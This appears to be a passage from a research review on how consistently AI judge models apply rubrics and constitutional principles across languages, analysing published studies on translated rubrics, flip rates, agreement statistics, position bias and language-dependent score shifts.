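*mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges that write out their reasoning. The judges compared pairs of responses in 23 languages, with instructions to consider safety first and then qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and politeness. These instructions are closer to a short constitution than an exam key is. The researchers had GPT-4.1 translate the instructions and rubric into the language of the responses, and in another version they also made the judge reason in that language.

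| Judge | English rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, translated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.6% | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4% | 87.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.0% | 89.0% | 86.9% |

Translating the rubric lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points each for Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, by less than one point for Qwen3-14B, and by almost nothing for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-4B's average typically varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points over five runs, so its loss was larger than ordinary variation between runs. Making the judges reason in the other language lowered accuracy more than translating the rubric did, even for GPT-OSS-120B. If an experiment translates everything at once, a developer could easily blame the principle for an error in the judge's reasoning.

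A loss of 2.6 points means that at least 2.6 percent of verdicts changed. The true figure is probably higher, since some wrong verdicts will have become right. For GPT-OSS-120B, as for Jev, we can't tell from the equal averages how many verdicts changed.

The losses also depended on what the judge was assessing. With the translated rubric, GPT-OSS-20B lost 6.7 points on safety comparisons but only 1.0 on reasoning problems. Qwen3-4B lost 6.0 points on ordinary chat and 0.3 on reasoning. We would expect this if the rubric matters most when the responses alone don't show which is better. A judge can often work out which solution to a problem is correct regardless of the rubric, but it needs some standard to decide which of two replies to a dangerous request is better. If so, tests based on exam answers will underestimate the effect of translating a principle about values.

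A Persian (Farsi) rubric is a serious problem for some judges but doesn't lower the average accuracy of others, so Glider's results shouldn't be used to estimate how a stronger model would perform. With the rubric in Persian, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on Persian material fell from 85.2 to 79.2 percent, while GPT-OSS-120B's went from 88.7 to 88.9 percent. When Qwen3-4B also had to reason in Persian, its accuracy was 53.3 percent, barely better than chance.

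Training can also close the gap. After Anugraha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on judging tasks in 72 languages, it scored 87.3 percent with the English rubric and 87.5 percent with the translated one.

### Judges trained on translated rubrics

The language of the rubric can also matter when a judge is trained. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* fine-tuned judges with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 scored responses, translated into Spanish and Basque in two ways. The full translation put everything in the target language, while the partial translation covered only the user's request and the response, leaving the rubric and other instructions in English.

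They then tested the judges on 500 responses that GPT-4o had written to deserve particular scores from 1 to 5. Judges trained on the partial translation gave scores that correlated at 0.73 with the intended ones, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on the full translation.

Both figures come from tests with an English rubric, so they compare two ways of training a judge. The judges trained on the full translation had to switch from a Spanish or Basque rubric in training to an English one in the test, which may explain part of their lower score.

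The figures also do not measure whether a judge gives the same response the same score in two languages. Two sets of scores that correlate with the same reference at 0.73 and 0.56 could correlate with each other at anything from about −0.16 to 0.98, so the two groups of judges might agree almost completely or not at all.

The researchers did compare rubric languages at test time as well, and judges consistently did better with English rubrics than with translated ones. They then repeated the comparison on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses with scores from human annotators that differs more from the training data. Here most differences in correlation were marginal, but the size of the errors still favoured English rubrics at test time:

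| Rubric in training | Mean squared error, English rubric in test | Mean squared error, translated rubric in test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.42 | 5.31 |
| Translated | 2.96 | 3.46 |

However, the advantage of *training* with English rubrics reversed. Judges trained that way gave too many extreme scores on FLASK and made larger errors than judges trained on fully translated data. None of these judges did well. A mean squared error of 2.96 means a typical error of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale, so it would be unwise to base a general rule about rubric language on these results.

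Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the weaker results with translated rubrics. Professional translators corrected the machine-translated version of the 500-item test, making many changes, particularly to the Basque. For judges trained on fully translated data, scores didn't shift significantly after the corrections in any of six comparisons. But the statistical test is designed to detect a shift in one direction, so it could have missed corrections that raised some scores and lowered others.

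### When the rubric and the response share a language

Some evidence suggests that responses can receive higher grades when the rubric is translated into their language. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a set of health conversations whose rubrics are all in English. In exploratory checks, English answers to Spanish questions often received higher grades than Spanish answers did. When the researchers translated the rubrics into Spanish, the average grade of the Spanish answers rose.

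They give no figures, but they cite the result as a reason for evaluating only in English. They also cite Hisada and colleagues (2026), who found that English rubrics can penalise appropriate answers in Japanese and that many of the criteria need adapting to the Japanese medical system.

A higher grade isn't necessarily more accurate. The English rubrics may have made the judge too harsh on Spanish answers, or the Spanish rubrics may have made it more lenient towards all answers. Grading English answers with the Spanish rubrics would help distinguish these explanations. If it helps to have the rubric and the answer in the same language, the Spanish rubrics should raise the grades of Spanish answers more than those of English answers.

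The Mozilla.ai experiment covers all four combinations of policy and response language, and its results are mixed. When the policy was in Farsi instead of English, Glider's average score fell by about 0.25 points for Farsi responses and 0.74 for English ones, which fits the idea that a matching language helps. But FlowJudge's average rose by 0.07 for Farsi responses and 0.40 for English ones, which is the opposite pattern. GPT-5-nano's results don't fit either, since its rejections rose from 11 to 13 for Farsi responses and fell from 18 to 7 for English ones. The benefit that Liu and colleagues noticed in Spanish may therefore be specific to their judge, their rubrics or that language.

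Translating only part of a prompt can also have large effects. A summary on the website OpenTrain describes an experiment in which six judge models assessed AI coding agents on 55 software development tasks, using prompts in English, Arabic, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi. For Hindi, the rate of satisfactory verdicts fell from 42.8 to 23.2 percent when only part of the material was translated. Changing the judge's language could also reverse the ranking of the underlying models. In constitutional AI, reversing the ranking of two responses would make training reward the response it would otherwise have discouraged.

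### The missing test of a full constitution

A search found no experiment that translates a full constitution and compares the resulting pairwise labels one by one. The nearest result, *From Constitutions to Control*, "translates" Claude's constitution into 329 scoring criteria rather than into another language. Each criterion comes with a definition, a scoring scale, the passage it is based on and guidance for the judge. These criteria would suit a language experiment because researchers could see which ones produced different scores in Spanish. Researchers could start smaller by repeating the scoring in *Apertus* with the Swiss AI Charter in German or French.

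Some of the missing evidence may not require a new experiment. In the tests of Jev and of the judges in *mR3*, each judge evaluated the same items under an English and a translated rubric. Researchers could calculate a flip rate from the saved outputs by counting the items on which the two verdicts differ. If the original verdicts are no longer available, other researchers could rerun the *mR3* comparison, since Anugraha and colleagues have released their models, data and code. Safety comparisons would be the best place to start because GPT-OSS-20B lost the most accuracy on them and they are the closest to the judgments a judge would make under a constitution.

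## The same standard applied to translated conversations

A developer who keeps the constitution in English still needs the judge to apply it to conversations in Spanish, Hindi and Yoruba. Most multilingual studies of judges test this by translating the material being judged and counting how many verdicts change.

In an earlier paper, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu gave five judges the same material in a total of 25 languages and reported a discouraging average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. The figure is low partly because of how the test was designed.

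### Low agreement about answers that were all correct

Fu and Liu's material covered five tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving maths problems, translating, summarising and continuing a dialogue. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. Each judge marked every answer as correct or incorrect and also scored it from 1 to 5. The figure of 0.3 is, if anything, too high, since the averages across all judges and tasks are 0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect marks and 0.17 for the 1-to-5 scores.

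Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, because wrong answers that match across many languages are hard to find. A perfect judge would therefore have labeled every answer "correct", and even a fairly good one would have done so for nearly all of them. When almost all labels are the same, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high, as with the refusal labels discussed earlier.

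Aya Expanse, for example, accepted 96.86 percent of the answers on XQuAD, the set of questions about passages, and rejected 3.14 percent. Agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.9686² + 0.0314² = 0.939. Its kappa of 0.30 implies observed agreement of 0.939 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.939) = 0.957, so its verdicts in an average pair of languages matched on about 96 percent of the answers.

The same calculation for all five judges gives the last column of this table:

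| Judge on XQuAD | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 96.9% | 0.30 | 95.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69.3% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa but only the fourth-highest raw agreement. GPT-3.5 has the highest raw agreement, mainly because it accepts almost everything. The few answers it rejects are rarely the same ones in different languages.

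Some of the inconsistency is real, though. Llama 3.3 rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, and its raw agreement of 69.3 percent is barely above the 66.9 percent we would expect by chance. Knowing which answers it rejected in German would hardly help predict which it rejected in Thai. On summaries, GPT-3.5 accepted 56 percent, close to an even split, so lopsided labels can't explain its kappa of 0.17. Its verdicts in any two languages matched on only 59 percent of the summaries, on average.

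Fu and Liu found that verdicts in European languages were closest to those in English. On the passage questions, Cohen's kappa between verdicts in English and those in Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths answers, the kappa between one judge's Telugu and English verdicts was 0.002.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On translations, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a higher kappa than the 72-billion-parameter version. Aya Expanse's multilingual training gave it no clear advantage either, and it did particularly badly on maths. Fu and Liu suspect that a judge needs to be good at the task it is judging as well as at the language.

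They also tried different prompts with GPT-4o. When it scored the passage answers under a general rubric, asking for an explanation raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32. Replacing the general rubric with a detailed description of each score then lowered kappa to 0.22. This suggests that a more detailed constitution may not produce more consistent verdicts. But GPT-4o probably didn't need much guidance to recognise a correct answer, and it might need more to decide what "least invades privacy" means.

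Since every answer was correct, a judge could only err by rejecting a good one. The experiment therefore couldn't detect a judge that accepts bad answers in some languages, which is the more worrying failure for a judge of harmful content.

### Choosing between two responses in English and Chinese

Yin's experiment is closer to constitutional AI because the judges chose between two responses. The 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an English test in which one response in each pair objectively follows the user's request better. Yin produced two more versions of every pair, one in Chinese and one that mixes Chinese and English, as bilingual people often do when they write about technical subjects. Four judges compared each pair in both orders, which gives 838 verdicts per judge in each version.

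The first two columns of figures below show how many verdicts differed from the English ones. The other three show how often the judge changed its choice when the two responses swapped places.

| Judge | Flips, Chinese | Flips, mixed | Swap changes, English | Swap changes, Chinese | Swap changes, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
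| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |

The judges most sensitive to order in English were also the most sensitive to translation, so reordering and translation may both mainly affect pairs on which the judge was undecided.

The order of the responses also affected verdicts more in Chinese and mixed text than in English. On average, swapping the responses changed 12.1 percent of verdicts in English, 14.9 percent in Chinese and 18.1 percent in mixed text. Gemini's rate was more than twice as high in mixed text as in English. A developer who checks a judge for position bias only in English would therefore underestimate it in other languages.

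Yin has no rerun baseline, but the answer key offers another way to look for a real effect. GPT-4.1 Mini was right 77.9 percent of the time in English and 71.7 percent in Chinese, counting ties as wrong. It switched between right and wrong on 14.1 percent of the comparisons. Of the 838 comparisons, then, about 118 switched and the number of right verdicts fell by 52, which means that 85 became wrong and 33 became right. The other judges show the same pattern:

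| Judge | Right in English only | Right in Chinese only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 85 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57 | 32 |

New errors outnumber corrections by roughly two to one. The two columns would be about the same if the judges were equally good in both languages and merely noisy. Random variation could still account for many of the flips, but it probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy of three to six points.

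The translation itself may have caused some of that drop. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the pairs, and no bilingual person checked that it had preserved the mistakes in them. Yin's automatic check flagged 19 pairs with suspicious changes in length or numbers. Without them, the flip rates for Chinese were slightly lower, at 9.8 to 13.8 percent.

High accuracy didn't guarantee stable verdicts. On the 100 pairs that weren't designed to mislead, the judges averaged 92.7 percent accuracy in English, their best result, but they changed 12.9 percent of those verdicts in Chinese, about the same share as on the whole test.

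Yin also tested whether judges prefer English. Each judge compared the better response from a pair with its Chinese translation, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges called a tie in 82.3 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 97.5 percent (DeepSeek V4 Flash) of comparisons. When they chose a version, all four picked the Chinese one more often than the English one. This was clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose Chinese in 15.0 percent of all comparisons and English in 2.6 percent. So a preference for English doesn't explain why the judges were worse at comparing responses in Chinese.

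### Newer judges on a balanced test

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* avoids lopsided labels in its test of exam answers by pairing each of the 311 questions once with the correct option and once with a wrong one. The instructions stay in English. The kappas across the 23 languages were 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen3.8-27B.

All three figures are far above Fu and Liu's average, but much of the difference comes from the balanced labels, so the figures don't show that judges became two or three times as consistent in a year. We can estimate how much the labels contributed by calculating the kappa these judges would have had if they had seen only the correct answers.

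With evenly split labels, GPT-6.1's kappa of 0.95 means that an average pair of languages agreed on 97.5 percent of verdicts. Its accuracy was 96.1 percent. If it accepted 96.1 percent of the correct answers, and languages agreed on those answers as often as on the whole test, the agreement expected by chance on the correct answers would be 0.961² + 0.039² = 0.925. Kappa for those answers would then be (0.975 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925), or about 0.67.

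| Judge | Implied raw agreement | Kappa on the balanced test | Estimated kappa on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Jev | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.5% | 0.63 | 0.35 |

By this estimate, Qwen3.8-27B is no more consistent than the better judges of 2025, although its published kappa is about twice theirs. GPT-6.1 would still be much more consistent than every judge that Fu and Liu tested. The balanced design accounts for roughly 0.28 of the rise from 0.30 to 0.95, and everything else accounts for the other 0.37.

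The tasks differed as well as the judges. Fu and Liu's judges could look up the answer in a passage for one task and had to assess a translation for another, while the newer test depends on what the judge already knows. The three newer judges are easier to compare with each other because they saw identical questions, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.95 comes from the models and how the researchers ran them. For instance, GPT-6.1 could reason briefly before answering, but Qwen3.8-27B couldn't.

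When a question has one correct answer, an accurate judge is also consistent. A judge that is right about 96 percent of the answers in each of two languages can disagree with itself on at most 8 percent of them. That limit doesn't apply to "least invades privacy", because a judge can give two different but defensible verdicts on the same response.

The same study includes a task that depends more on taste. The judges compared responses in 47 language varieties that people had rated for qualities such as cultural relevance. GPT-6.1, which had a large lead on exam questions, agreed with people's preference 72.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than Jev (74.6 percent) and Qwen3.8-27B (74.7 percent). When the judges rated single responses, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's. The responses weren't translations of one another, so the researchers couldn't measure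 consistency between languages on this task, and GPT-6.1's kappa of 0.95 isn't an estimate of its consistency here.

Even among exam questions, the gap between English and other languages varies by subject. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to 11,478 exam questions, in English and 14 other languages. The gap was smallest in maths and engineering, and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, which a constitution probably resembles more.

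### Accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones

Two judges with similar flip rates can make opposite mistakes. In a low-resource language, one might start accepting wrong answers while the other starts rejecting correct ones. The balanced test can show which mistake each judge makes.

In the seven low-resource languages, which include Yoruba, Burmese and Welsh, Jev changed about 12 percent of its English verdicts, and most of those changes were new errors. In 8.25 percent of its verdicts in these languages, it accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, so Jev accepted about one in six of the wrong answers because they were in another language. The same error occurred in 1.88 percent of Jev's verdicts in high-resource languages and in only 1.03 percent of GPT-6.1's verdicts in the low-resource group.

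Qwen3.8-27B had the opposite problem. In every group of languages, when its verdict changed, it was usually rejecting a correct answer that it had accepted in English. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted the wrong option, Qwen3.8-27B rejected the right one, and GPT-6.1 judged both correctly.

When applying the privacy principle, a judge with Jev's pattern would miss invasions of privacy in Yoruba that it catches in English, while one with Qwen3.8-27B's pattern would penalise harmless answers. Fu and Liu's design would have revealed only the second problem and made Jev look much more reliable in these languages than it is.

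The amount of training text in a language doesn't fully predict how well a judge will do in it. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 77.5 percent of the time in Yoruba but 96.8 percent in Albanian, though the dataset classes both languages as low-resource. GPT-6.1, the strongest judge, varied much less between languages. Its accuracy fell from 97.3 percent in English to 93.1 percent in Yoruba, its lowest result, while Jev's fell from 93.6 to 74.9 percent.

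### Higher scores for weak responses

Judges that score one response at a time can also give systematically higher scores in some languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges and four preference models on the same responses in 23 languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' scores averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian.

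The preference models showed a stronger pattern. They tended to give higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). The language of the instructions can't have caused this effect, because these models read only the conversation, with no rubric. It might have caused the effect in the four judges, because the researchers translated the judges' instructions along with the content.

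The differences persisted with newer judges. On safety questions, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score differed by 0.63 points between Hindi and English, and Qwen3-32B's differed by 1.28 points. Both judges were most generous in Hindi and strictest in English.

A shift of this kind can go undetected in pairwise judging. One test question is why free speech leads to hate speech. Skywork, a preference model, gave the weaker response, which accepts the premise, −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, but it scored the better response, which challenges the premise, higher in both languages. If switching to Ukrainian adds eight points to both scores, the difference between them stays the same, and so does σ(s_B − s_A), the model's estimated probability that response B is better.

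The shift matters when someone sets a pass mark. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set a single threshold for all languages at the median score. On the safety questions, Skywork then accepted 23 percent of the responses in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian, although it picked the better response in 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs. On the test's harder chat questions, the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates by language averaged 43 percentage points across the four preference models. A developer who uses a judge to filter out harmful responses would let more of them through in the languages that the judge scores more generously.

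Most of the gap behaves like a fixed bonus for each language. Subtracting each language's average score reduced the gap in acceptance from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. The rest remains because the bonus varies between responses, which can also reverse a pairwise choice if one response gains more than the other.

### Leniency or poor discrimination

Judges may appear lenient in languages with less training text because Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the weaker response from each pair, which they did to avoid having most scores bunch at the top of the scale. If a judge understands Hindi less well than English, it may miss what is wrong with a bad response and score it higher, but it may also miss what is right about a good response and score it lower. An experiment that scores only bad responses would detect only the first effect, which looks like leniency.

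*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tests AI judges on reading comprehension exercises in 122 languages, among other tasks. The good version of each exercise is intact, and the bad one combines a passage, question and answers from different exercises. In lower-resource languages, judges tended to score the good versions lower and the bad versions higher.

To measure this, Son and colleagues take the gap between the average scores of good and bad versions in each language and divide it by the largest gap in any language. Their Language Consistency Index is the average of these ratios. If the gap is 4 points in English, 3 in Spanish and 2 in Yoruba, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. A judge with equal gaps in every language gets 1. A fixed bonus doesn't change the index, since adding a point to every Yoruba score leaves the Yoruba gap at 2. A developer who also wants to detect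 such a bonus has to compare average scores as well.

Some of Zhou, Resck and colleagues' results also suggest poor discrimination between responses. After they subtracted each language's average, the preference models' scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. The models were also sometimes much worse at choosing the better response in some languages. One of them, URM, chose it in 97 percent of ordinary chat pairs in English but only 56 percent in Hebrew, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Pairwise tests can therefore sometimes reveal the shift in scores, as long as researchers look at each language separately.

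Discrimination can't be the whole explanation, since Skywork's Ukrainian scores rose sharply while its choices remained mostly right. The researchers suggest that models inflate scores when they are unsure. Consistent with this, the preference models gave higher scores in languages where the text was harder for a language model to predict. But within a single language, three of the four models tended to give less predictable chat responses lower scores, whereas uncertainty alone would have raised them.

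The direction of the shift also depends on the judge. M-Prometheus, a model trained for multilingual judging, gave weak responses to safety questions an average score of 2.43 in English but only 1.67 in Arabic and 1.76 in Hebrew. It was stricter in those two languages, where many of the other judges were generous. A developer would have to measure the shift for the judge they use.

The general rule may not extend to Yoruba or Telugu, because all 23 languages have a reasonable amount of text online, and the researchers class even Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource. The sources also disagree about how the test set, M-RewardBench, was translated. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, who used it, describe it as professionally translated by people, while Son and colleagues describe it as machine-translated and warn that clumsy translations can affect a judge's verdicts. If Son and colleagues are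 right, bad translation may account for some of the apparent effect of language.

Son and colleagues avoided translating most of their test for this reason. On its main part, which covers 18 languages, 12 judges and preference models picked the better response 68.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The safety results were worse, with GPT-4o choosing the safe response over the harmful one in only 38 percent of pairs and GPT-3.5 in 8 percent. Both apparently preferred a helpful answer to a refusal, which is the kind of preference a written principle is supposed to override.

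### Comparing languages without translated responses

Researchers can avoid translation by having models write new material in each language. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same settings for each language. GPT-5-mini, following English instructions, scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. The researchers checked whether it ranked the six models in the same order in all three languages.

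They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. For grammar, readability and fluency, they report a tau of about 0.70 or more between the three languages. For coherence, tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and they conclude that judgements of coherence don't transfer between languages.

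The published averages don't support that conclusion. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence scores, followed by Llama 3.3 70B, then Mixtral, with Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. Only the order within the top and bottom pairs changes. Calculating tau from these averages gives about 0.8 or more for every pair of languages. The paper's appendix also describes the rankings for Finnish and Hungarian as stable, which contradicts the main text. Until somebody resolves these discrepancies, the experiment is weak evidence that judges are inconsistent about coherence.

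Llama 3.1 8B's grammar scores averaged 1.61 in Estonian, 2.22 in Finnish and 2.23 in Hungarian. Its Estonian may really be worse, or GPT-5-mini may grade Estonian more harshly. The scores don't show which, because the content wasn't the same in each language. Native speakers could help, but the study had them only for Estonian, and three of them agreed only moderately about which dialogues were coherent, with a kappa of 0.385.

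### When the two responses are in different languages

So far, the judge has mostly compared responses in the same language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also paired an English answer with one in another language, and told the judges to ignore the language when choosing. Only one answer in each pair was correct, sometimes the English one and sometimes the other.

Suppose a judge chooses correctly 90 percent of the time when the right answer is in English and 70 percent when it is in Swahili. The 20-point difference measures its preference for English. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English, but they differed when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse still almost always preferred English, while M-Prometheus almost always preferred the language of the question.

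Overall, the language of the answers affected the verdicts more than the language of the question did. The researchers report the same result for pairs in a single language, but their printed formulas for that case appear to swap the effects of question and answer. This is probably a slip, but it makes the result from mixed pairs safer to rely on.

Yin's judges, by contrast, showed no preference for English over Chinese. Yin let the judges declare a tie between two versions of the same good answer, and they usually did. Zhou, Luo and colleagues required their judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer, so a judge that couldn't tell which was right had to choose on some other basis. Their languages also included Swahili and Yoruba, in which two of the judges scored close to chance even when both answers were in the same language. A preference for English may therefore appear mainly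 when a judge is unsure.

Fluency is another possible explanation. Earlier research suggests that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict, and a model trained mostly on English will usually find English easier to predict. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. When they compared pairs with the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus still favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Language explained the most beyond perplexity for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

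The perplexity figures are somewhat noisy because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style before the researchers could measure its perplexity. They acknowledge that this could exaggerate the role of language.

Mixed pairs can arise in constitutional AI when the model being trained sometimes answers Spanish prompts in English. A judge biased towards English could then label the English response as preferred even when the Spanish one fits the principle better.

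## Which principles keep their meaning in translation

Some principles require the judge to look for something in the text, such as a refusal, while others require it to interpret the text, such as by deciding whether a response is safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compared how consistently AI judges apply both kinds of criteria across languages. The judges were much more consistent on refusals than on cultural sensitivity. The results for warnings and safety are harder to interpret, partly because rewording a response in English often changed as many verdicts as translating it.

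### Six criteria in six languages

The May 2026 experiment used six models as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-Mini and Llama 3.3 70B. For each response, a judge answered six yes-or-no questions about whether the response refused outright, was helpful, explained its decision, gave enough warnings, was safe, and handled cultural details accurately and appropriately.

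The responses answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether somebody qualifies for a credit card, and 56 requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar topics. GPT-4o-Mini wrote all the responses in English, and Google Translate translated the requests and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. GPT-4o-Mini also reworded each advice response ten times in English.

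The criteria stayed in English, so the experiment shows which concepts a judge applies consistently to translated material. It is only indirect evidence about which principles would keep their meaning when translated.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha averaged over the judges, with average raw agreement between pairs of versions in brackets. The alphas for advice in six languages leave out GPT-4o-Mini on refusal, safety and cultural sensitivity, where it gave every response the same label.

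| Criterion | Violence and crime, six languages | Advice, six languages | Advice, ten English rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.93 (96.6%) | 0.34 (99.8%) | 0.70 (99.2%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.87 (93.8%) | 0.47 (94.4%) | 0.29 (90.0%) |
| Explanation | 0.77 (90.6%) | 0.76 (89.3%) | 0.31 (69.2%) |
| Warnings | 0.74 (88.9%) | 0.69 (92.6%) | 0.39 (87.1%) |
| Safety | 0.66 (93.4%) | 0.39 (93.8%) | 0.39 (92.6%) |
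| Cultural sensitivity | 0.42 (79.9%) | 0.32 (94.0%) | 0.33 (92.0%) |

On violence and crime, agreement was highest for refusal and lowest for cultural sensitivity by both measures. Every judge had an alpha of at least 0.86 for refusal. For cultural sensitivity, the alphas ranged from 0.02 for Gemma to 0.80 for Llama.

Gemini's refusal labels matched in 96.2 percent of language pairs, but its cultural sensitivity labels matched in only 58.5 percent. Its alpha of 0.17 for cultural sensitivity implies that it answered "yes" and "no" about equally often, so 58.5 percent is only slightly better than chance.

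Warnings have a higher alpha than safety on both kinds of content but lower raw agreement, so which principle is more stable depends on the measure. Both measures can be misleading here because most judges gave nearly every response the same safety label.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, because it called a large share of the advice responses unsafe. For the safety of advice, it had the highest alpha of any judge (0.58) but the lowest raw agreement (80.0 percent). So when a judge regularly uses both the safe and unsafe labels, a fifth of its safety verdicts can differ between two languages.

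### Criteria that were unclear in English

The judges disagreed about safety even without translation. On the English advice responses, raw agreement between different judges was 73.8 percent, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

The wording of the criterion probably explains much of this. Its examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". Taken literally, that makes almost any answer about somebody's creditworthiness unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it roughly that way, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges rated most of the same responses safe. Even a perfect translation of this criterion might not produce consistent verdicts, because the English is ambiguous.

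The cultural sensitivity criterion has a similar gap. It covers how a response should treat cultural details in the user's request, but not what verdict to give when the request contains none. On the English responses about violence and crime, different judges agreed on cultural sensitivity 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent on refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts and found that Gemini sometimes checked for any mention of cultural details and sometimes for stereotypes or discrimination.

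Even a criterion that sounds observable can contain a vague word. The judges had to decide whether a response gave *enough* warnings, and Command-A's verdicts on advice matched in only 70.3 percent of language pairs. A principle based on whether the response contains any warning would probably produce more consistent labels, but it would also reward useless warnings.

Judges may find omissions particularly hard to assess. In one case, a user asked for the likely credit score of a woman in Nairobi, and GPT-4o-Mini replied in one sentence, predicting a score between 700 and 750. Gemini labelled the English version safe but called the Hindi version unsafe because the reply gave a definite answer about a regulated subject with no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict, so the English verdict was wrong.

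The researchers found that Gemini was generally better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. A principle that requires a disclaimer may therefore produce less consistent verdicts than one that forbids an insult.

### Translation compared with rewording

Raw agreement on the advice responses was lower between English rewordings than between languages in 34 of the 36 combinations of judge and criterion. For safety, the average rate of disagreement was 6.2 percent between languages and 7.4 percent between rewordings. A researcher who had only the translated versions might have attributed all 6.2 percent to language.

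The judges differed in ways the averages don't show. Gemini's safety verdicts differed in 12.8 percent of language pairs and 22.1 percent of pairs of rewordings, so it was much more sensitive to phrasing than to language. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 20.0 and 15.2 percent. Some of its inconsistency across languages may come from language itself, but most could come from wording or random variation, since all the judges ran at their default temperature.

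The rewordings were an imperfect baseline because they changed more than phrasing. GPT-4o-Mini had to make one version more enthusiastic, another more hedged, another only one or two sentences long, and another longer than the original. Some changes of verdict would therefore be correct, especially for the criterion about explanations.

Suppose the shortest of the ten versions drops the explanation and the other nine keep it. A perfect judge would answer "no" for the shortest version and "yes" for the rest. Ten versions form 45 pairs, and the judge's answers would differ in the nine pairs that include the shortest version, so its raw agreement would be 36/45, or 80 percent. If two versions lacked an explanation, raw agreement would be 29/45, or 64 percent. The observed average was 69.2 percent, so the judges may have been mostly right about which versions included an explanation.

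This objection is weaker for safety and cultural sensitivity, because GPT-4o-Mini was instructed to preserve the facts and the overall assessment when rewording. On those two criteria, the English rewordings are reasonable evidence that phrasing alone can cause about as much disagreement as translation.

The same problem affects studies that translate the judge's instructions. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the rubric and everything around it, Gemma 3's scores rose by 0.83 points on average. But Gemma gave unusually low scores with the English prompt used for comparison, averaging only 2.29 out of 5 on question answering even though the answers were human-written references. Its scores were also higher with the other prompting strategies, including ones written entirely in English. Much of the rise probably comes from replacing a prompt that didn't suit Gemma rather than from changing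 the language.

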